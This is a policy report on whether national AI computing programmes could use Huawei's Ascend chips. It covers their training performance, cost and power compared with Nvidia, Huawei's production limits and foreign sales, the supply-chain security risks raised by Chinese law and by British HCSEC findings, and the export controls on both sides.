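OhmyNews' *화웨이·딥시크가 정의하는 '차세대 데이터센터'*, a Korean column, notes that Nvidia has refined its libraries for more than 15 years and that Huawei's CANN has fewer well-tuned operations. It also describes a shortcut in which a company such as DeepSeek tells Huawei which operations its model uses most, so that Huawei can tune only those. This works well for a large customer with one important model, but a national programme might have 300 research groups running different code, and Huawei is unlikely to tune its software for each of them.

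Even groups that already use Ascend may have to redesign their software for the 950 series, which has a new architecture. Tom's Hardware suggests that this work may be slowing adoption. The architecture also adds a style of parallel programming closer to Nvidia's, which may make it easier to move software from CUDA later.

### What developers have trained on Chinese chips

The best-documented training runs are Huawei's own. In 2025 its engineers reported training a 135-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend chips at more than 50% utilisation. They reached 30% on about 6,000 chips with a 718-billion-parameter model, which is divided into specialised parts that exchange a lot of data. Meta reported 38–43% for its largest Llama 3 model. Ascend chips can therefore train large models with respectable efficiency, at least when Huawei's own engineers do the training.

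Companies other than Huawei have had mixed results with its Ascend chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips, despite help from Huawei engineers, and had gone back to Nvidia for training. DeepSeek later optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Ascend. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei's systems could run V4 from the day of its release. This is good evidence that Ascend chips can run an advanced model, but not that they can train one.

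DeepSeek is now training its next main model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to unnamed people quoted in a November 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The report credits The Information with first reporting the plan. The sources say that if DeepSeek succeeds in training V5 mainly on Chinese chips, it would show that these chips can handle large-scale training at the frontier. DeepSeek did not comment, and neither the number of chips nor the share of the work done on them is public. In September Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said he expected many developers to start training on the 950DT in 2027, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. DeepSeek may therefore be training V5 on older chips or an early batch of the 950DT.

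Alibaba's chief executive has said that the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips, according to an AFP report in The Korea Times, *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. But until recently Chinese developers mostly preferred Nvidia chips for training, even if they used domestic chips to run their models. A technical report on V5 or the next Qwen that detailed the hardware, utilisation and failures would be much stronger evidence than anything available now.

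### The same training capacity from Nvidia and Huawei

Suppose Portugal's science ministry wants a cluster that delivers 3.6 quintillion useful 8-bit operations a second. Nvidia's B300 performs 5 quadrillion at its peak, or 2 quadrillion at an assumed utilisation of 40%, so the ministry needs 1,800 chips. An Ascend 950DT delivers 0.4 quadrillion at the same utilisation, so the ministry needs 9,000. If its researchers reach only 30% utilisation on the Ascend chips because their code is less well tuned, it needs 12,000.

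Huawei has not published the 950DT's power, so the example assumes 770 watts, in line with the Atlas 350's electricity use per operation. It adds 40% to both suppliers' chip power for servers and networking but leaves out cooling. The failure rate comes from Meta's Llama 3 run.

| | 1,800 Nvidia B300s | 9,000 Ascend 950DTs | 12,000 Ascend 950DTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed utilisation | 40% | 40% | 30% |
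| Power of the chips | 2.5 MW | 6.9 MW | 9.2 MW |
| Power with servers and network | 3.5 MW | 9.7 MW | 12.9 MW |
| Average time between interruptions | 28 hours | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Price of the chips | $108 million at $60,000 each | about $330 million | about $440 million |

The Ascend cluster draws about 2.8 times as much power in the better case and 3.7 times as much in the worse one. These assumptions may favour Huawei, because SemiAnalysis estimates that CloudMatrix384 drew about 1.5 kilowatts per chip in total, and at that rate 12,000 chips would need more than 17 megawatts.

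The chips add more to the cost than electricity does. At €0.10 per kilowatt-hour, running the 12,000-chip cluster all year would cost about €8 million more than running the Nvidia one. The 12,000 chips would cost about $330 million more than Nvidia's, or 40 years of that extra electricity. Huawei would have to sell the 950DT far below its Chinese price to compete. Using the cheaper 950PR would bring the price of 9,000 chips down to about $108 million, but its memory has only a fifth of the B300's bandwidth, and Huawei designed it for running models.

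The interruptions are manageable if Huawei's recovery system works as promised. With one 10-minute stop every four hours, the cluster loses about 4% of its time, plus any work done since the last saved copy. If each stop took two hours, it would lose about a third of its time.

### How many chips can Huawei make?

Outside estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September Bloomberg reported Huawei plans that implied output of about 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000 Ascend chips of all kinds, including those with dies that TSMC made before Huawei lost access to them.

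Sales figures point to the upper half of this range. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's 2025 AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion. The brokerage Bernstein estimates about $8.2 billion, according to ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*. At about $13,000 per 910C board, the price at the start of 2026, that revenue would equal roughly 600,000 boards. This is only a rough check, because Huawei also sold cheaper chips and complete systems.

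Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's target for 2026 is about 750,000 Ascend 950PRs and that its AI chip revenue is expected to be $12 billion. The Wall Street Journal also gives 750,000 for Huawei's latest chip, but both reports may rely on the same plan. Bloomberg had earlier reported a plan for 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Nobody has published a count of the AI chips Huawei has made this year.

An EU AI Gigafactory needs at least the computing power of 75,000 H100s. In peak 8-bit arithmetic, that is about 148,000 Ascend 950s, or a fifth of Huawei's reported target for the year. The 12,000 chips in the Portuguese example are less than 2% of that target, so Huawei could supply them if it put Portugal ahead of customers at home.

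Those customers are already short of chips. The 910C had sold out in China by August, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reports that DeepSeek restricted its chatbot in November to free up computing power for training. It also reports that Huawei has installed many of its newest chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, which the research group Epoch AI estimates has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American data centre.

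### Wafers or memory?

One limit on supply is SMIC's yield, the share of dies on each wafer that work. SMIC makes Huawei's chips without the most advanced lithography machines, which export controls keep out of China. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield for Ascend chips was close to 40%, up from about 20% a year earlier. Neither company has confirmed this, and no reliable figure for the Ascend 950 is public.

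By a rough estimate, making 600,000 Ascend 910Cs a year would take less than a sixth of SMIC's capacity for 7- and 5-nanometre chips, though they compete for it with phone processors and other companies' chips. Each 910C uses two 910B dies of about 665 square millimetres, and a standard wafer has room for about 80 dies. At a yield of 40%, 32 of them work, enough for 16 910Cs, so 600,000 would take about 37,500 wafers a year, or 3,100 a month. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to increase its 7- and 5-nanometre output fivefold to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies that it started from about 20,000.

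Tom's Hardware blames the shortage mainly on SMIC's slow expansion, but the arithmetic suggests that high-bandwidth memory may be at least as serious a limit. Since the United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024, Chinese chip makers have relied increasingly on the grey market, where it typically costs several times what foreign buyers pay, according to The Standard.

Huawei says the 950 series uses memory it designed itself, but does not say who manufactures the memory. Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) reports that no Chinese company was producing high-bandwidth memory in volume as of late November 2026. Either Huawei has a source that analysts have not identified, or it is drawing on stocks and small production lines. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports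 that Huawei also plans to disclose a new design with twice the pin density of memory now in mass production, but this can help only once a company is able to manufacture it.

CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, is the most likely to ease the shortage of high-bandwidth memory. It has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's H200, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says mass production could follow in 2027. In 2025 SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026, enough for only about 250,000 910C chips at eight stacks each.

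### What has Huawei sold abroad?

In September 2026 Xu said Huawei had no plans for a full international expansion, because it could not meet demand in China. He said it was supplying limited volumes to some countries where demand was particularly strong, but did not name them.

In November Huawei began selling its 950PR and 950DT AI chips and Atlas 950 systems in South Korea, according to *Huawei начала продавать ИИ-ускорители в Южной Корее* (2026), a Russian article based on a DigiTimes report. The security company SK Shieldus is one of the distributors. *화웨이 AI NPU 서버, 4분기 韓 상륙…엔비디아에 도전장* (정, 2026) reported that Huawei had signed up its distribution partners by July. No buyer or quantity is public. People in the industry expected the chips' power consumption and Korean suspicion of Chinese technology to hold back sales, according to 聯合新聞網.

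Huawei also opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to customers outside China on 30 November. Renting suits Huawei because it can serve foreign customers in small amounts and give the capacity to Chinese customers when foreign demand is low. TechNode does not name any foreign customers or say where the chips are. A government would have to find out whether its data would go to China and whether BIS would treat renting an Ascend chip as using one.

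Most deployments elsewhere are only plans. Malaysia is considering the 910C for its sovereign cloud, and Huawei's cloud chief for Latin America said in June that the company was considering deploying Ascend chips there (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered older 910Bs, numbering in the low thousands, to customers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not completed a deal. The only system with a reported chip count is still the eight-chip server at the Malaysian launch in May 2025.

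Other Chinese suppliers are even less of an option. Hygon and Cambricon each had about 4% of the Chinese market in 2025 by Bernstein's estimate, and neither appears to have a documented, sizeable foreign sale of data-centre accelerators. Their Chinese customers are buying whatever chips they can get. Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller company, has doubled its deliveries to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to 100,000 chips this year and given it some meant for internal use, according to a source quoted by The Standard. A ministry considering any of these suppliers would have no large foreign customer to ask about breakdowns, spare parts or software support.

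## Is Chinese hardware in a data centre a security risk?

Chinese AI chips carry some security risk, and how much depends on what the data centre does and how tightly its operator controls outside connections. There is no public proof that Huawei has deliberately put a backdoor (a hidden way in) into any of its products, but British examiners found hundreds of ordinary flaws in its telecoms equipment. Chinese law also lets the state demand a company's help and learn of software flaws before customers can fix them. These risks matter far more for a cluster that holds tax records or classified files than for one that trains open models on public data.

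### What could go wrong

Huawei, or someone in its supply chain, could build a hidden function into a chip or its firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the chip. An accelerator is a good place for one because it normally handles data and model weights unencrypted. But a copied model would still have to leave through the operator's network. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model come to 1.12 trillion bits. Sending them at an inconspicuous 1 million bits a second would take 13 days, so an operator that blocks unknown destinations and records outgoing traffic has a fair chance of noticing.

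Sabotage needs much less communication than stealing data. A short signal, or a date stored in the firmware, could make the chips stop or return slightly wrong results. Repeating sample calculations on another supplier's hardware would catch some errors, but it would not reveal a hidden function that has yet to be triggered. Chinese officials have raised similar fears that Nvidia's chips could be shut down remotely.

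Attackers exploit ordinary mistakes more often than deliberate backdoors, and American products contain such mistakes too. In July 2025 the security company Wiz described a flaw in the Nvidia software that keeps customers' programs apart on a shared server. The flaw could have let a malicious customer take over the whole server and reach other customers' data and models. A national programme with hundreds of research groups on one machine faces the same danger from any supplier's software. The programme can reduce the risk by installing fixes quickly and giving sensitive projects their own servers.

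A supplier that maintains the system may not need a backdoor, because the customer has already given it access. Its engineers may log in from abroad to diagnose faults and install updates, and anyone who steals or commandeers their accounts can do the same. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, tested a Chinese Yutong bus inside a mine, away from outside signals. It found that the manufacturer had remote access for updates and diagnostics, and could in theory use it to stop the bus. Ruter reported no misuse. In an AI cluster, this kind of access could expose models and data, and a malicious update could do anything a hidden function could. To reduce these risks, the operator can open the connection only for agreed work, monitor what the engineers do and test each update on a few machines first.

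Finally, the supplier could stop providing parts and support. This could disrupt the cluster for longer than a hack, though it would give an attacker no data. In October 2025 China blocked exports from the Chinese operations of Nexperia, a chip maker based in the Netherlands, after the Dutch government took control of the company. European carmakers soon ran short of simple chips. Huawei might also hold back spare Ascends for commercial reasons, since it cannot meet demand at home. American law discourages other companies from servicing them. Isolating the cluster from outside networks would not help, but a buyer can stock spare parts and make sure its researchers' code can also run on other chips.

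### What Chinese intelligence law requires

Critics of Huawei rely heavily on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work "in accordance with the law", as quoted in The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* adds that intelligence agencies may request "necessary support, assistance, and cooperation" under Article 14. Article 16 lets their officials enter restricted places and read or collect files.

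The critics infer from this that an agency could ask Huawei for passwords, source code or a doctored update, and that Huawei would have to comply. The Strategist argues that the duty applies worldwide, so it would cover equipment Huawei has sold abroad. But the law does not mention backdoors or define "cooperation".

Huawei's defence rests on a 37-page opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which the company submitted to the US telecoms regulator in 2018. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, a Financial Times article, sets out its main claims:

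- No Chinese law empowers the authorities to demand backdoors.
- Chinese law protects companies' "legitimate interests" against intelligence agents.
- Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China are beyond the territorial reach of the intelligence law.
- The authorities may demand help with counter-espionage only for clear and specific goals.

Huawei's security chief, John Suffolk, relied on such legal advice when he told a British parliamentary committee that the company had no obligation to spy for Beijing, according to SecurityWeek. China's vice-minister of foreign affairs, Zhang Yesui, has acknowledged that companies must assist intelligence work but says China asks them to obey local law abroad.

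Other lawyers disputed the opinion. Lester Ross, a partner at WilmerHale in Beijing, told Yang that the point about backdoors was "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate. Wang Congwei of the Beijing firm Jingshi said that Huawei "cannot refuse". Paul Haswell of Pinsent Masons in Hong Kong called the question of territory a distraction, since a company that refused the state would face consequences whatever the law said. Pieke, Drinhausen and Ohlberg, of the German think tank MERICS, object that Huawei's analysis leaves out the State Security Law, which they consider the key part of the framework.

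The London law firm Clifford Chance reviewed the opinion for Huawei and called it "a sound analysis", but noted that it was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* points out that Clifford Chance also advises Chinese state-owned companies and a Huawei supplier.

No court has ruled on any of this. Zhong Lun may well be right that the statute does not expressly require a backdoor, but that would reassure a foreign buyer only if Huawei could refuse an improper demand. A partner at a Chinese law firm told Yang that there was no way to challenge such a demand in court. Microsoft, by contrast, won an appeal against an American demand for data stored in Dublin, although Congress then changed the law.

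Even if the Chinese state can compel Huawei to cooperate, it has reasons to use that power sparingly. The discovery of one deliberate backdoor could destroy much of Huawei's business abroad, so an intelligence agency would probably save backdoors for valuable targets. A university cluster is unlikely to be such a target, though a defence ministry's might be.

### The duty to report flaws

Since September 2021, China has required suppliers to report software flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. The rules also restrict researchers from publishing details before the supplier has had a reasonable chance to release a fix, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. The stated purpose is defensive. Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, describes it as ensuring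 that suppliers patch flaws promptly and guide their users.

The reports can also reach people who break into networks. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the industry ministry shares the reports with China's national computer emergency centre, whose partners can read them through a database. One partner is the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), the security ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government.

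Suppose Huawei's engineers find a serious flaw in the Ascend software on a Monday. Huawei must tell China's industry ministry by Wednesday. If Huawei takes six weeks to write a fix and a Portuguese ministry takes two more to test and install it, Chinese officials could know of a way into the cluster for nearly eight weeks before it is closed, though they would still need a connection to the cluster to use it.

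It is hard to tell how often this happens. Microsoft judged in 2022 that the rules had "likely" contributed to an increase in Chinese hackers' use of previously unknown flaws, but Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. They show that the security ministry can get the reports, but not that it has used a flaw in Huawei's products against a Huawei customer.

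Buying American chips does not entirely avoid China's rules on reporting flaws. Cary and Del Rosso explain that companies doing business in China must report flaws in products they use as well as in those they make. A Chinese cloud company that finds a flaw in Nvidia's software must therefore report it. In 2021 the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business after the company's staff found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and told its American maintainers without promptly telling the ministry.

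### What British examiners found

Most of the published technical evidence comes from telecoms. In 2010 the British government and Huawei set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury to examine equipment for British phone and broadband networks. Huawei owned the centre, but staff there needed high-level British security clearance, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had the final say over what they examined. A board chaired by the NCSC's chief executive, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, reported on the centre's work each year.

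The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) advised the government that the risks from Huawei's equipment had been sufficiently mitigated. By 2018 the board would give only "limited assurance", and its *Annual Report 2019* (2019) explains why. HCSEC completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. Some were elementary, such as factory-set passwords and programs that an outsider could disrupt by sending them more data than they had room for. Some flaws from earlier versions remained in newer ones.

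The examiners also could not be sure that the code they were reading matched the software running on the equipment. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into the binary that the equipment runs. HCSEC tried to rebuild four products from source and compare the results with Huawei's binaries. Huawei's process for producing software was so disorderly that the NCSC considered the exercise impractical on any useful scale. Finding no flaws in the source code would therefore not have proved that the software running in British networks was free of them.

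The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects it identified. This supports Huawei on those defects, but it is weaker evidence that no backdoor existed, because the examiners could not match the code they had read to the products in use, and a capable intelligence service could disguise a backdoor as an ordinary mistake. HCSEC examined only Huawei's products, so its reports cannot show whether Nokia's or Ericsson's were any better.

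The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that in 2020 Huawei fixed every flaw HCSEC had reported and supplied eight product builds that examiners could link to their source code. The board still saw "no overall improvement" towards the quality the NCSC expected. Nobody outside the government can use later reviews to update that judgement, because ministers stopped publishing them after 2021, according to City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. In *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, Total Telecom could not establish whether anyone was still writing them.

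Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027, prompted more by American export controls than by any new flaw in the equipment. That May, Washington had restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. Huawei would have to redesign some products around unfamiliar parts, and the NCSC feared that it could no longer give sufficient assurance of their security. Anyone examining Ascend chips today would face the same difficulty, because Huawei does not disclose who makes the memory for its newest models.

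### From technical findings to the EU's 5G toolbox

The EU's member states combined technical and political tests in their 5G toolbox of January 2020, a set of recommended measures for mobile networks. It recommends that governments assess each supplier's risk using factors such as its links to a foreign government, the laws of its home country, the quality of its products and its ability to keep delivering. Under the toolbox, governments should then restrict high-risk suppliers and, where necessary, exclude them from the most sensitive parts of the network. It also recommends using several suppliers, so that no operator depends on a single one.

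The EU's 5G security toolbox was not binding, and governments applied it unevenly. By June 2023 only ten member states had restricted high-risk suppliers. The European Commission then declared that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than their competitors, and it has since proposed binding rules in its revision of the Cybersecurity Act. The toolbox's most useful precedent for a computing programme is that it distinguishes equipment by function. A government could keep Chinese equipment away from the systems that manage users, passwords and updates while allowing it in a separate cluster for low-risk work. This is harder with Huawei's largest Ascend systems because they come with Huawei's own networking.

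### How far is a data centre like a phone network?

| | Phone network | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Thousands of masts and exchanges | One or a few guarded buildings |
| Outside connections | Open to traffic from the public | Limited to approved users, or none |
| What an attacker could read | Calls, messages and locations | Training data, users' requests and model weights |
| Effect of a shutdown | Loss of emergency calls and mobile service | Loss of the research and services on that cluster |
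| Changing supplier | Years of work across a country | New servers in one place, and new software |

The board noted in 2019 that most British operators blocked outsiders from reaching equipment that did not need to be publicly accessible, which made flaws harder to exploit. A data centre can go much further by running a cluster with no outside connection, where staff bring in data and updates on media they have checked. This isolation makes stealing a large model very difficult, but it is not perfect. The Stuxnet virus, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, is thought to have entered an isolated plant on a USB stick.

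Few national programmes can isolate their main cluster, because researchers and start-ups need to log in from elsewhere. These users also send large files in and out every day, which makes a stolen model harder to spot. Isolation suits a government running a model on classified documents much better than one serving 300 university groups.

The risk also depends on who sets up the network. In 2018 Huawei completed a national data centre for Papua New Guinea. In 2020 the Australian Financial Review disclosed a report, written for the country's government, that found outdated encryption and central network switches not protected by the firewalls. Intruders could therefore have gained remote access without setting off alarms. Huawei replied that the project met industry standards and the customer's requirements. No data theft came to light, but the case shows how a data centre can lose its natural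 advantage over a phone network if the buyer cannot check the supplier's work.

There is no well-known equivalent of the British reports for Ascend chips, although a government or large customer may have examined them privately. *Ascend-CC* (2024), one of two technical papers describing protections, proposes a way to shield data and models on an Ascend chip from the rest of the server. The chip checks at start-up that its firmware is signed with the manufacturer's key. This blocks a hacker's forged update, but the buyer still has to trust Huawei, which controls the key.

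Fully homomorphic encryption reduces the need to trust a chip with sensitive data. It lets the chip calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer without ever having access to the underlying data. *AscendFHE* (2026) adapts this method to the Ascend 910B3. These calculations take far longer than ordinary ones, which makes them impractical for training large models, and encryption cannot stop a chip from shutting down.

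### Would an inspection be enough?

Huawei objects that governments exclude it because of its origin and disregard technical evidence. Its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) quoted the NCSC's finding on state interference and called for unified security standards across the telecoms industry. The objection has force, because a rule based only on nationality would reject a well-secured Chinese server and admit a badly secured American one. It would also give suppliers no credit for opening their code to inspection, which Huawei did in Banbury to an extent that few of its competitors have matched.

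The usual reply is that an inspection covers only the version inspected. HCSEC had about 40 staff and aimed to examine each relevant product every two years. Huawei now plans a new generation of Ascend chips roughly every year, with many software updates in between. A supplier under pressure could pass every test and then send a harmful update. The buyer could refuse updates, but would then have unpatched flaws that the industry ministry in Beijing might already know about.

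That reply applies to every supplier. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, and no inspection of the previous version would have prevented it. Suppliers differ in how likely it is that someone will use an update as a weapon, and laboratory tests cannot measure that. Pieke and colleagues conclude that choosing suppliers for 5G is therefore a matter of political trust.

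A government can still decide how much trust each use requires. If a Chinese-built cluster trains weather models on public data, its operator can inspect the equipment, supervise maintenance and accept the risk that the machine might stop working. If the cluster holds intelligence files or a commercially valuable model, a single theft cannot be undone. For these uses, a government has good reason to exclude a supplier that might be unable to refuse its own state's demands, even without proof that the supplier has done anything wrong.

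## Does losing foreign customers weaken China's AI industry?

Losing foreign customers does Huawei little harm at present, because it can sell all its AI chips in China. When a foreign government turns Huawei down, it leaves more computing power for Chinese laboratories. Lost foreign sales would matter more if Huawei's output exceeded Chinese demand, but prices and shortages in late 2026 suggest that this is not close. Chinese laboratories suffer more from limits on which chips they can buy or rent than from Huawei's lost sales. Some of those limits come from Beijing, which has held up imports of Nvidia chips that Washington allows.

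### Denial or market share

Americans who want to keep Huawei out of foreign data centres disagree about how freely to sell American chips. One group wants to deny China computing power, which Feith (2026) argues is what China's AI industry lacks most. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate banking committee, he proposes restricting China's access to chips, whether bought or rented, and above all to the machines that make them. He argues that selling China more chips would help its companies train better models, build stronger cloud services and export AI infrastructure.

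The other group wants American technology to be so widely used that Chinese suppliers never gain the revenue, scale and developers they need. Lilly's *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports* reports that Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, has argued that "winning developers worldwide" is vital to American competitiveness. A researcher who learns CUDA writes code that runs best on Nvidia's chips, so colleagues who reuse it need those chips too. If she can get only Huawei's chips, she learns CANN instead, and her code and bug reports make Huawei's products more useful to the next customer. Nvidia would profit from this strategy, but the mechanism is real. Domino Theory reports that David Sacks used the same reasoning after the Huawei launch in Malaysia, writing that the American AI stack "needs to be unleashed to compete".

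Those who prioritise market share and those who prioritise denying China chips disagree most openly about sales to China, but they can also disagree about a sale to Malaysia. When a Malaysian data centre orders from Nvidia, Huawei loses a customer, which supporters of the market-share strategy count as a gain. Supporters of denial want to know first whether ByteDance will rent the chips. The Trump administration has followed both strategies at once, promoting American AI packages abroad while limiting what foreign data centres may rent to Chinese companies.

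Some proposals fall between the two. In November 2025 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended moving from a "sell model" to a "rent model", according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Chinese companies would use controlled chips only through the cloud, so an American provider could cut them off. A month later President Trump chose to sell China an older chip, the H200, but not the newer Blackwell and Rubin generations. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials seem to have concluded that these sales could slow China's push for independence without giving up the American lead.

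### What a lost export costs Huawei

The market-share argument depends on whether Huawei has chips to spare. Let S be the number of chips it can make in a year, D the number Chinese customers would buy at the current price, and X the size of a foreign order. If Huawei charges the same price at home and abroad, losing the order costs it:

lost revenue = price × the smaller of X and (S − D), or zero if D exceeds S

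Huawei sells the remaining chips from the order in China.

Suppose a foreign government cancels an order for 50,000 Ascend 950PRs at $12,000 each, worth $600 million, and that Chinese customers would buy a million such chips a year. Nobody publishes that annual figure, but it is plausible. TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by December 2025.

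| Chips Huawei can make | Chips to spare | Revenue lost with the order | Extra chips for Chinese customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750,000 | 0 | $0 | 50,000 |
| 1,020,000 | 20,000 | $240 million | 30,000 |
| 1,200,000 | 200,000 | $600 million | 0 |

If Huawei meets its reported 2026 target of 750,000 chips, the cancellation costs it nothing, and Chinese customers gain chips with about as much total 8-bit speed as 25,000 Nvidia H100s. If the foreign buyer had offered 10% more than Chinese customers pay, Huawei would instead lose $60 million. If the only goal is to deny China computing power, Huawei's exports therefore help for as long as the shortage lasts.

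At 1.2 million chips, Huawei loses the whole $600 million, but a single order matters little to a company of its size. If half the price were profit, the order would earn Huawei $300 million, about 1% of the 180 billion yuan (roughly $25 billion) it spent on research and development in 2024. Ten such orders would matter, but only if Huawei had half a million spare chips to fill them.

Extra production also lowers costs. In a 1994 study of memory chips, the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that costs fell by about 20% on average each time a company doubled the total number of chips it had made. At that rate, making 500,000 more Ascends after the first two million would cut the cost of each new chip by about 7%. During a shortage, Huawei doesn't lose this saving when a foreign buyer leaves, because its factories make the same number of chips either way.

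Foreign developers can be worth having even during a chip shortage. Huawei says more than 5,200 developers a month work on software for Ascend, according to Boursorama. Nvidia claims several million for CUDA, although the two companies probably count differently. Suppose a foreign programme bought 3,000 Ascends for 300 research groups, and two people in each group adapted their code. Those 600 people would equal more than a tenth of Huawei's monthly figure, and the chips would use 0.4% of its planned output. This gives Huawei a reason to serve a few foreign customers now, especially universities, whose software others can reuse.

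The effect also depends on the size of the programme. A purchase of 3,000 chips hardly affects Huawei's revenue in either case. The EU's seven AI Gigafactories would matter, but even at the minimum size they would need more than a million Ascend 950s, which Huawei could not supply today even if it stopped selling in China.

### When would foreign sales start to matter?

Several changes would show that Huawei's output had overtaken demand at home:

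- Huawei cuts the Chinese price of a chip before its successor arrives.
- Chinese customers can get Ascends without waiting.
- Huawei drops its limit on foreign sales and offers discounts or loans abroad.
- Chinese laboratories stop paying large premiums for Nvidia hardware.

None of these had happened by the end of November 2026. In September Huawei was still raising its prices and could not meet Chinese demand. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times its price a year earlier, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report published by CNA. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes the gap between China's demand for computing power and its supply as still widening.

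Unsold stock is a less reliable sign. VietTimes' *Doanh thu của "ông lớn" chip AI hàng đầu Trung Quốc* reports that Cambricon's inventories more than doubled in the first nine months of 2025, to 3.7 billion yuan, while its sales grew 25-fold. The company was preparing for expected orders.

A surplus could also come from falling demand. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times describes a Chinese AI industry struggling to make a profit. If investors lost patience and laboratories cut their orders, Huawei could have chips to export without building new production lines. It is already exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

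A surplus would not quickly make Huawei as large as Nvidia. TrendForce relays a December 2025 estimate that even 4 million Huawei chips in 2027 would provide only about 2% of Nvidia's total computing power. But governments keep AI hardware for about five years, and their researchers' code lasts longer. So a programme that signs a contract for delivery in 2028 should not assume that today's shortage will still protect Huawei from the effects of losing that order.

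### China's limits on American chips

China began to limit purchases of American AI chips while Washington was relaxing some of its own controls.

- August 2025: Beijing told companies to stop buying Nvidia's H20. Nvidia halted production, which left about 700,000 promised chips idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.
- November 2025: Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on the rest.
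- December 2025: Trump said he would allow H200 sales in return for a 25% fee. Chinese officials held emergency meetings and considered making companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with each H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).
- January 2026: in the week that BIS formally opened the way to H200 sales, Chinese customs told agents that the chips could not enter. Officials also warned technology companies not to buy them unless necessary.
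- August 2026: ByteDance and Tencent received the first approved deliveries. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.
- November 2026: about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to two people quoted by CNA.

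According to Jordamøn's blog post *Two Can Play at That Game* (2026), Shanghai and other cities had also begun to require state-owned data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese suppliers. No comparable rule seems to cover private data centres nationally, so Beijing relies on import approvals and warnings to influence companies such as Alibaba.

American licences made little difference while those approvals were missing. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that deliveries were still negligible, although Washington had licensed more buyers. Several large Chinese internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each, according to CNA. The same article cites a report by The Information that total approvals might stay below 200,000 chips, and that Beijing wanted companies to use the H200 for training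 and Chinese processors for running models.

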